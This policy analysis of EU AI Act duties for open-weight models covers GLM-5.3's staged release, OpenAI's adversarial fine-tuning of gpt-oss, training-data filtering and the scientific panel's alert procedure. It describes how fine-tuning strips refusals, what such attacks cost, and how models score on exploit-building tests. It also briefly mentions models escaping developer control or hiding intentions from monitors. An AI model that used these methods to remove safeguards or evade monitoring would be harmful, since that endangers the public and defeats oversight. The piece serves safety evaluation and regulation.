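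### Whether one open release lowers the duties on later models

One open release can lower the Code's requirements for later models, although it affects security much more than testing.

Signatories normally have to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a weaker model than the one available for free. But the exemption applies even if the developer of the downloadable model didn't test it properly, so one careless release could lower the security requirements for every signatory with a weaker model. Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity and has no such exception, though the Commission has endorsed the Code as a way of meeting that duty.

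Whether one model is inferior to another can depend on the ability tested. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), compares GLM-5.3 with Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored higher on Toolathlon, a test of using software tools (76.5 to 73.0), but GLM-5.3 scored higher on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to attack hardened software (54.4 to 32.2). A model could therefore be worse overall than the best downloadable model but much better at attacking software. The exemption does not specify whether to compare models overall or risk by risk. Comparing them risk by risk fits the Code's purpose better, since a thief might want a model for the ability in which it leads.

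The Code also relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
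- The company knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

A company that meets these conditions can skip the outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires, and it does not have to give independent testers free access after release. If the conditions hold for every identified risk, it also does not have to update its report every six months. It still has to identify the model's risks, run the benchmarks and write a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

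Another developer's open-weight model will rarely qualify as the reference. It must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have had a full assessment, with a Model Report received by the AI Office. The company relying on it must also know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes it does if it has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the weights. A public download supplies the weights but usually not the training data or the original developer's internal test results. Models from before July 2025 are probably too weak to help with a new frontier model, which would score well above them.

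A company can more easily use its own models as a reference, because under the Code it counts as knowing them well enough. But a hosted model would make a poor reference for an open-weight one with the same abilities, because people who download the open-weight model can remove its safeguards, which creates a different route to harm.

A gradual increase in capability may be harder to catch. A company might release a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and judge each difference too small to matter. Each model can serve as the reference for the next if it has completed the full assessment and the AI Office has its report. After several steps, the latest model could be much more capable than the last one that outsiders evaluated. The rules on material risk and safety margins should make a careful company stop before that happens, but the chapter does not limit the number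 of steps.

If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. Six months is reasonable for a hosted model, which the company can restrict in the meantime, but not for a downloadable one.

### Who has signed, and what binds the others

By 9 September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's list, and xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Several signatories publish model weights, including Mistral AI, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. Many of their downloadable models are too small to count as a systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not apply to those models even if the developer has signed it.

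Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not on the list, so the Code does not cover the makers of some of the most capable downloadable models, including the Kimi and GLM series. Meta refused to sign in 2025, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025).

The Act binds these companies anyway. If they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market, they must notify the Commission and carry out all four Article 55 duties. They must also show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, because they can't rely on the Code. Even if the model is open-source, Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, and to provide it on request.

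Non-signatories are not bound by the Code's timetable. Neither article gives a date by which a non-signatory must show that its methods are adequate, and none of the Act's duties described here requires it to send a safety report before release. The AI Office may have to ask for the documents, and it may not know to ask if the developer thinks its model is outside the class and notifies nobody.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

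A developer outside the Code may still take precautions before releasing a model's weights. Z.ai launched the hosted version of GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company therefore planned to delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

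Z.ai's GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, the programs that turn a security flaw into a working attack. Z.ai therefore had good reason to closely examine the safeguards of the more capable GLM-5.3.

The stages of the release overlapped. Axios reported a tiered programme for selected security partners, but other customers did not have to wait for those partners to finish. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), Z.ai initially also offered the model through its coding subscription, its ZCode programming tool and its API, which lets other companies' software use the hosted model. Z.ai released the weights last, and Hugging Face now shows about 410,000 downloads in a month.

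The two-week wait also applied only to the large model. Before it ended, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. People had already been using Flash under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. A smaller model may well be less dangerous, but the article reports no cybersecurity results for Flash.

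It is uncertain whether GLM-5.3 has systemic risk under EU law. The model activates 40 billion parameters per token, so on the usual estimate it would reach the compute threshold at:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 40 × 10^9) ≈ 42 trillion tokens

The large amount of further training also counts, which would lower that figure. Z.ai does not state in its model card how many training tokens it used or whether it notified the Commission.

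The card discloses a fair amount about what the model can do. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks about finding vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, the highest in Z.ai's comparison. Within two hours it solved 105 of the 869 tasks on ExploitGym, which involve building working attacks, while GLM-5.2 solved 29. Its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, still well below the 76.5% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3's cyber tests itself and described the time limits, tools and settings in some detail, so others can try to repeat them with the weights.

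The card describes the model's cyber skill as "emergent" and says it developed faster than Z.ai expected. This is only partly right, since Axios reported that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities. DeepLearning.AI's account reconciles the two, saying that Z.ai wanted a model that could find flaws and got one that was also much better at exploiting them. The Code's forecasts are meant to prepare companies for this kind of jump. A signatory would have had to estimate when its models would reach the next tier of cyber risk and describe the safeguards it would then need.

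Much less is public about the safety work. The model card does not give results from the two-week evaluation, name the security partners, describe what they tested or explain which safeguards Z.ai changed. It is also unclear whether the partners had the full weights, which they would have needed to test modified versions.

Z.ai also claimed that GLM-5.3 and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to a summary by baeke.info (2026). The company keeps a public ledger of them, but it had disclosed only 53 when the summary appeared. Withholding the rest is reasonable because details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but it meant that outsiders could check only about 2% of the claim.

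Two weeks is about ten business days, half of what the Code suggests for most evaluations, though Z.ai may have started testing before the launch. The greater concern is that the company announced the timing before it had finished testing. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported at the launch that the weights would follow in two weeks, after additional safety evaluation. This suggests that Z.ai expected to publish whatever the tests found, perhaps with better safeguards, though it could have extended the delay if it found something serious.

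The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI would not fully replace the Code's assessment, because Tse and colleagues deliberately leave out loss of control. Under the Code, Z.ai would have had to assess that risk and give the AI Office its reasons for publishing the model. Z.ai did hold back the weights without signing any commitment to do so, and it warned defenders before anyone could download the model. But it did not publish what test result would have made it hold the weights back for longer.

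## Testing a model for what others could turn it into

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people retrain the model on their own data, merge it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and share the results. These derivative models can be much more dangerous than the original, so testing only the original understates the risk of publishing it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how much further training can change a model's test results. Researchers at OpenAI gave the company's gpt-oss-120b a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. It scored zero because it refused to answer, which someone who saw only the score might have mistaken for a lack of dangerous knowledge. The researchers then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and it scored higher than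 their estimate for human experts, which was about 20%.

Developers often report how frequently a model refuses harmful requests. This helps predict how the model will respond to ordinary users, but not how it will behave after someone retrains it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that training on ordinary, harmless data can also erode safeguards unintentionally.

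Few developers report testing modified versions of their models. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, each from a different organisation, and found such tests only for gpt-oss. Other developers may have run them without publishing the results, and the survey covers only models released by October 2025.

### Worst-case testing and marginal risk

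Worst-case testing measures what a model could do after a capable adversary has modified it. The tester plays the adversary, changing the weights to make the model perform as dangerously as possible before testing it. Fine-tuning is the usual method. People can also alter a model by merging it with another or removing parts of the network, but researchers have studied these changes much less.

The result depends on how hard the tester tries. Tse and colleagues think these tests give a better upper bound on the danger than ordinary tests do, but a failed attack shows only that that attack failed. Somebody with better data or more money might succeed.

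Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. To estimate it, testers compare the new model with a baseline, such as the best model that people can already download.

Worst-case testing and marginal-risk assessment can give different answers about the same release. A worst-case test would show a serious danger if a modified model could guide a novice through most of a biological attack, but the marginal risk would be small if another downloadable model could already do the same. Conversely, a small model might be nowhere near catastrophic but still add risk because it is the first that can run on a cheap laptop and write convincing fraud messages in Hungarian.

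Marginal risk also depends on the choice of baseline. For an attacker, a hosted model with the same abilities is a poor substitute for a downloadable one if the developer would notice the attack and close the account. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's hosted o3 model that had no refusals, to represent what an adversary might get by evading o3's safeguards. This comparison tends to understate the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, because evading safeguards takes effort and doesn't always work.

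A model's marginal risk can fall during testing if other developers release stronger models, even though the model itself is no safer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, an update of the Chinese model R1. During testing, Alibaba and Moonshot AI released two stronger open-weight models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI concluded that these models had advanced so far that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the biological abilities available in open-weight models.

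### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training. The researchers simulated this adversary using the reinforcement learning tools OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

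The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and its general abilities stayed about the same. They then made two specialised versions. For biology, they trained the model to search the web and gave it expert data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

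The model's abilities after this training compared with those of its rivals as follows:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions about biological threats | Worse | About level with all three |
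| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Average of four outside biology tests | About level | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity even after this training, and the company published the weights in August 2025.

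The biology results support a modest claim about marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same adversarial training, so those models could probably do more than the table shows, which would make gpt-oss's real lead smaller. Still, gpt-oss led on some tests, and the researchers acknowledge that its release may have added a small amount of biological risk.

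The cybersecurity results are much less reassuring today. Specialised training barely helped gpt-oss, mostly because the model was bad at long tasks in general. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Newer open-weight models are much better at such tasks, as GLM-5.3's success at building working exploits shows, so the same training might now help much more.

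The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone who made that many attempts on a live system would probably be detected. But a well-funded group could make them unnoticed on its own copy of open-source software, and only one would have to succeed.

### What the outside reviewers could change

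OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. It gave them a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and methods, and a one-hour question session with the researchers. SecureBio also worked with OpenAI on the four outside biology tests in the table.

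The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones. It added training data on finding errors in protocols, created a test from protocols that were not online, and tried the model with stronger tools. The review therefore improved the tests themselves.

But OpenAI limited what METR (2025) could recommend. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and better ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. These limits are a sensible way to get useful advice before a release, but they would exclude any recommendation that takes two months to carry out, even if it would fix a serious flaw.

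Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and included no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws, that their tools were simple, and that their results were noisy. They did not test whether adversarial training could help gpt-oss improve AI systems, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level in that area. They also used a near-final version of the model rather than the exact one OpenAI released.

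OpenAI has since relied on the study for gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models for classifying content. In the technical report on these models, OpenAI applied the earlier worst-case results without repeating the tests, because it had fine-tuned the models from gpt-oss without adding biology or cybersecurity data. Reusing the results seems reasonable for such a small change, since anyone who wanted a dangerous model could start from gpt-oss. It would be much less reasonable after substantial training in programming or long tasks, because such training could help with cyberattacks even if none of the data was about them.

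### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If people can undo a model's refusals so easily, it makes sense to prevent the model from learning dangerous things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

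The researchers filtered the data in two stages. A program searched each document for a list of keywords, and about 92% passed without further checks. A small language model then read the rest and decided which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Much of that was presumably harmless biology, but they saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

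O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering held up for as many as 10,000 training steps, more than ten times longer than safeguards that developers add after training. Those usually fail within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen.

Filtering also kept working after harmless fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge, while circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes dangerous material, quickly stopped working. This matters for downloadable models because most people who fine-tune them have no interest in weapons and will not check whether they have damaged a safeguard.

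Ten thousand steps is still a low barrier for a serious attacker. The researchers' attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training data may be harder to get than computing power. They note that the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make. But a government or a large criminal group could afford that, and nobody has established how much data an attacker would need.

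A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text. They point out that a person who can find the right text could also read it without a model, but a capable model could still help a novice understand and apply it.

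Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI filtered some harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared gpt-oss's biology scores with those of o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. This shows that a developer can filter its data and get little protection. It doesn't contradict the Deep Ignorance result, because a model can still learn a lot from half a dataset.

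Later work also suggests that the method suits some risks better than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science works fairly well, but removing a niche topic or toxic language does not produce durable safeguards. This may be because, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, a model needs precise facts from a few documents to help with a biological weapon but can be abusive without any special knowledge.

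Cyberattacks are probably the hardest case, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. A model that has never read about software vulnerabilities would be worse at fixing them, and researchers do not yet know whether filtering can separate defensive from offensive knowledge. The Deep Ignorance models were also small, were not trained as chatbots, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless biology, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to a model the size of GLM-5.3.

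### How AISI ranks the safeguards

AISI ranks both data filtering and full-access audits among the most important safeguards. Filtering can make a model less dangerous, and an audit measures how dangerous it still is. A developer has to start filtering before the main training run but may not find out that the filtering failed until testers examine the finished model. The developer might then have to choose between retraining from scratch and keeping the weights private.

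AISI thinks other safeguards have more limited uses. Filters shipped with the weights are easy to remove, but they can prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users. AISI also thinks tamper-resistant training is worth researching, even though current methods are weak, because a method that lasted would protect every copy.

The ranking reflects the best guesses of AISI's safeguards researchers, who say future work could change it. AISI staff also helped run the Deep Ignorance study, so their support for filtering is not fully independent of that study. The case for audits is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether any particular safeguard works. A developer that has filtered its data well can show it with a worst-case test.

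### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues build this kind of testing into a framework for deciding whether to publish weights. It has four dimensions:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what rules people use the model;
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm with it;
- the enabling capability, meaning the abilities that make the harm possible;
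- societal resilience, meaning how well society can prevent the harm or recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula, so developers have to use their judgement to weigh them.

Some argue that open-weight models should have lower capability thresholds than hosted ones. Even if two models are equally able to find software flaws, only the developer of the hosted model can watch for attacks and block them. Releasing the other model's weights also makes it available to everyone at once, from casual users to well-funded groups.

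This argument is persuasive, but developers who apply it could count the same danger twice. If a developer tests only the shipped model, a lower threshold makes up for what people could add by modifying it. A worst-case test already includes those modifications, so the threshold needs a smaller reduction, mainly for the loss of monitoring. Tse and colleagues do not say how large either reduction should be. They also say thresholds could rise over time if outside researchers prove good at finding and fixing problems in open models.

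The framework then places a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer finds | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from modified versions | Publish the weights with normal documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Restrict or stage access, for example to approved researchers or a hosted service |
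| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable risk | Suspend or postpone the release |

The yellow zone is the hardest for a developer that wants to publish weights. Access restrictions keep the risk tolerable only while they last, so the developer should move the model into the green zone before allowing unrestricted downloads. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of this approach. The example is useful but hardly impartial, because some of them work for Z.ai.

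The framework excludes loss-of-control and systemic risks from the harms it analyses, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes these worse than offering a hosted model. That is a reason to expect no extra danger from openness, but developers should still test for these risks, because a model that evades human control would be a problem in either form and nobody could withdraw every copy of a downloadable one. The exclusion is also somewhat inconsistent with the rest of the framework, which adopts an earlier framework's red lines, including loss of control, and asks developers to disclose how they monitor a model's reasoning, partly in case the model hides harmful intentions.

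Readers who know the AI Act may misunderstand the exclusion of "systemic" risks. Tse and colleagues do not define the word, but they may mean broad social effects such as labour market disruption, which is how the International AI Safety Report, one of their main sources, has used it. The systemic risks that the Code of Practice lists under the Act include biological attacks, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the framework covers all three as misuse. A company could therefore follow the framework and assess several of the risks the Act calls systemic, while believing it had left systemic risk out.

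### How small increases add up

Tse and colleagues recommend the most demanding tests for open-weight models that exceed the best hosted ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. This saves effort on minor releases. But open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, so a very dangerous open-weight model could get less scrutiny because a better hosted model exists.

Comparing each release only with the last one has a similar weakness. As an invented example, suppose that people using downloadable models carry out ten serious cyberattacks a year. Developers agree to publish a new model only if it raises the expected number by no more than 10%. Five companies then publish one after another, and each model adds exactly 10%:

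| Release | Expected attacks per year | Added by this release | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 10.0 | – | – |
| First | 11.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Second | 12.1 | 1.1 | 21% |
| Third | 13.3 | 1.2 | 33% |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 1.3 | 46% |
| Fifth | 16.1 | 1.5 | 61% |

Every company follows the rule, but the total rises by 61%. After eight such releases, it would more than double. A company that tested only its shipped model might not notice any increase, because the model would refuse to help with attacks.

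An absolute limit of 15 attacks would stop the fifth model. Its developer could fairly complain that the model adds only 1.5 attacks, while the four earlier ones added 4.6 in total and remain available. With a fixed baseline, where every company had to compare its model with the original ten attacks and could raise the total by no more than 25%, the third model would already fail.

The total need not rise if defenders keep up. If they cut the expected number of attacks by a tenth after each release, the number would fall from 11.0 to 9.9 after the first increase. This is the strongest argument for including societal resilience in the framework, but a developer should have evidence of such reductions before relying on them.

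Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases in risk could add up until open-weight models reach a high or critical level, and they recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated increase in risk should change the threshold for release.

### What an outside tester would need

An outside tester would need to receive the full weights in confidence while the developer can still decide not to publish them. The weights should be final or very close to final. Details of the training data and the developer's earlier tests would also help the tester decide where to look first.

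The resources a test needs depend on the attacker the tester wants to imitate. Someone with a few chips and modest experience can usually check whether a small model's refusals survive simple fine-tuning. A full test like OpenAI's needs reinforcement learning engineers, experts in biology and cybersecurity, suitable training data and possibly millions of dollars of computing time. Few universities or non-profits have all of this. OpenAI recruited 12 biologists with doctorates just for the comparison with human experts on one troubleshooting test.

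The Code's 20 business days could be enough for a team that already has its data and training tools ready, but a team starting from nothing would probably need months. Researchers also have no standard procedure, and Casper and colleagues note that small choices, such as the training data or how fast the model learns from it, can change the result considerably.

A weaker tester can still find dangers, but its failure to find any is weaker evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI could claim that even its own training tools did not make gpt-oss highly dangerous. A small non-profit could report only that its own attempt had failed, which would not reassure anyone worried that a government with far more money might succeed.

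The developer could reduce the cost by doing the adversarial training itself, to the outside tester's specification, and letting the tester evaluate the modified model. This would give the tester much better tools. But a developer that wants to publish has a reason not to try very hard, so the tester should be able to inspect the training records and make some modifications of its own.

Whoever does the training also creates the dangerous model that people worry others could make. OpenAI did not release its modified versions of gpt-oss, and an outside tester would need security good enough to keep its own modified versions from leaking.

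## The scientific panel and the qualified alert

The AI Act gives one group of outside experts, the 60-member scientific panel, a formal way to warn the authorities about a model. Its members can vote to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The panel can't stop a release, and it has no right to receive a model's weights before the public does. To send an alert before release, its members have to learn enough about the model from other sources.

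### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the Act created the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets its rules. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They sit as individuals and may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the panel's secretariat, which publishes the members' declarations of interest.

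The regulation also calls for the panel to include one to three nationals from each country in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Nationals of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 out of 60. The Commission can leave a country out if it has no suitable applicant or if including one would leave a gap in the panel's expertise.

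Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, blamed these quotas on pressure from member states. Zenner, who runs the office of a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job. He wanted the Commission to use the exception and look for specialists, particularly independent evaluators who had worked outside the big AI companies and uncovered models' abilities and risks.

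The Commission did not follow his advice on quotas, but it seems to have found many of the specialists he wanted. The European Commission's list of members includes 47 EU nationals, with all 27 countries represented, and one member each from Iceland and Norway. The other 11 members, out of a maximum of 12, come from outside the EEA, including two each from Canada, Britain and the United States. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. Another is Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR AI, according to El Cronista's *UN*, a report on a conference held beside the UN General Assembly in September 2026.

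The quotas also count nationality rather than workplace, which makes them easier to meet than Zenner implied. Mantas Mazeika, who holds one of Lithuania's two seats, was lead author on HarmBench, a widely used American test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Seven countries, including France and Germany, have reached the limit of three, so the quotas may have kept out a strong fourth candidate from one of them. Nobody outside the Commission can check this without the list of applicants.

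A more lasting difficulty is that the people who know frontier models best often know them through confidential work for the developers. The rules on independence and confidentiality could prevent panel members with this background from using that knowledge in an alert, or from working on the alert at all.

### From a suspicion to an alert

Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time without a request from the AI Office, but they will probably do it unpaid. The European Commission's regulation provides for payment only when the AI Office has asked for the work, and most members have academic jobs.

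An alert needs one of two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The panel must have "reason to suspect" either that:

- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level; or
- a general-purpose model meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as one with systemic risk.

The first ground can cover a model far below the compute threshold, if somebody has evidence of a particular danger. The second requires no such evidence, and the panel could rely instead on benchmark scores or an estimate of training compute, which makes this ground easier to use soon after a launch. Both grounds require only a reasonable suspicion, so the panel doesn't have to finish a full evaluation before issuing an alert.

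The alert must give a contact point for the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information its members have gathered themselves. If the weights are already public, this could include results from the members' own tests of modified versions of the model.

Members can also collect evidence at a hearing with developers, researchers or other outsiders. If three members request a hearing, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. The secretariat must publish the participants' names and the conclusions, so a hearing would be a poor place to discuss an unpublished method of attack.

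At least 31 of the 60 members must then vote for the alert. The regulation requires a majority of members, not of votes cast, so abstaining or not answering an email has the same effect as voting against. The panel's rules of procedure could make a majority easier to reach by using a silence procedure, in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing.

| Step | Whose support it needs | Time limit |
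|---|---|---|
| Start preparing an alert | Any members who want to | None |
| Hold a hearing | 3 members, then the chair | None |
| Request information from a developer | 20 members, then the AI Office | 2 weeks for the AI Office to decide |
| Send an alert | 31 members | None |
| Decide what to do about it | The AI Office | 2 weeks |

The Commission justifies requiring a majority by the possible consequences for the provider. That is reasonable, since an alert can lead to an investigation of a company, and an alert backed by 31 specialists will be harder to dismiss than a letter from two. But the requirement suits slow disputes about classification better than emergencies. A member who discovers a serious danger can warn the AI Office informally, but the two-week limit doesn't start until 30 colleagues agree.

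### What the AI Office must do with an alert

The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which also lets it correct or withdraw the alert. The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. These articles allow the Commission to demand documents and information, evaluate the model or require corrective measures. If the AI Office decides to use none of these powers, it must close the alert.

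The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, which suggests that an investigation would normally come next. The binding text is weaker, because under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers. The AI Office must therefore reach a decision but need not do anything more. It must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for information, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

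The two weeks run from the day the AI Office receives a complete alert. The AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel answers, so a decision on a vague alert could take much longer than two weeks. If the AI Office decides to evaluate the model, the evaluation takes more time, and anyone can keep downloading the weights in the meantime.

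The AI Office must inform the AI Board before it acts, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. The secretariat then appoints three panel members to advise the Commission on the measures.

The panel's vote sets a deadline for the AI Office to respond to a complete alert. Without an alert, an overworked office could put off investigating its own suspicions indefinitely. The vote gives the office no new powers, because it can also look into a model without an alert.

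### Asking a developer for information

The panel can't order a developer to answer questions. It has to ask the Commission to do so, and the AI Office decides whether the Commission should.

A request must come from a rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, with the authorisation of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking the developer's trade secrets into account. As with an alert, this period pauses if the AI Office asks a question. If the AI Office approves, the Commission can send the developer a formal request, and the developer needs time to reply.

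This procedure is poorly suited to alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. Recital 163 is clearly meant to let the panel get information for an alert, but members who start one themselves don't automatically have a rapporteur. One article of the European Commission's regulation says the Commission appoints the rapporteur, while another says the secretariat does, and the AI Office helps to run the secretariat. On a literal reading, members may therefore need the AI Office's cooperation before they can submit a request. The panel's rules of procedure might solve this, and a sensible AI Office would cooperate, but the regulation doesn't settle the point.

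Only the rapporteur and two contributors can see what the developer sends, and only for a limited time. They must first explain how they will keep it confidential, and the AI Office can refuse access if it expects a security problem. So if a developer's internal test results were the main evidence for an alert, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would not have seen them and would have to trust a summary from three colleagues who have signed a promise not to reveal confidential information.

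The restriction protects developers and the public, since detailed results on biological weapons could be dangerous if misused. But it makes evidence that anyone can check, such as a test of public weights, much easier to use in an alert than evidence from inside the company. The panel is therefore more likely to act after a model is released than before.

### Models that nobody has released yet

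The regulation, including Article 90, doesn't mention unreleased models, so whether the panel can issue an alert about one is a matter of interpretation.

The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) of the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a strict reading, the scientific panel therefore cannot issue a qualified alert about a model that is still in its developer's laboratory. But the notification duty can begin before training does, and it would be odd if the AI Office heard about a model that early while the experts who advise it had to wait for the release. Allowing alerts before release seems the better reading for a finished model whose developer has announced a release date, but a weaker one for an experiment that the developer may never publish.

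Even on the generous reading, the panel might not know that the model exists. The regulation does not require the AI Office to share developers' notifications or Model Reports with the panel. The Office may share them when it wants advice, but otherwise members depend on company announcements, press reports and their own contacts.

The panel also has no right to the model itself. It can request "documentation or information", and neither term easily covers model weights. An individual member could get better access if the Commission appointed them to evaluate a model on its behalf under Article 92. But the Commission would then have to take that member off any panel task the appointment could compromise, which might include helping to write the alert about that model.

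If the provider first launches the model as a hosted service in the EU, much of this uncertainty goes away, because the model is then on the market and panel members can test its behaviour like anyone else. The panel could still issue an alert before the provider releases the weights.

### The panel's first months

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission gained its full powers to enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during that year, and that it considered the AI Office able to act on the alerts despite its limited formal tools.

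But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). For ten of those twelve months, there was no panel to send an alert. The members then had two summer months to organise themselves before the full powers took effect.

They have since nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a former executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Moës runs The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. At the September conference, Moës and Gleave argued that the world had avoided a major AI catastrophe only by chance, or because the models involved in recent incidents had pursued very narrow goals.

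On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. It also discussed how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The European Commission's page on the panel gives no conclusions from the meeting.

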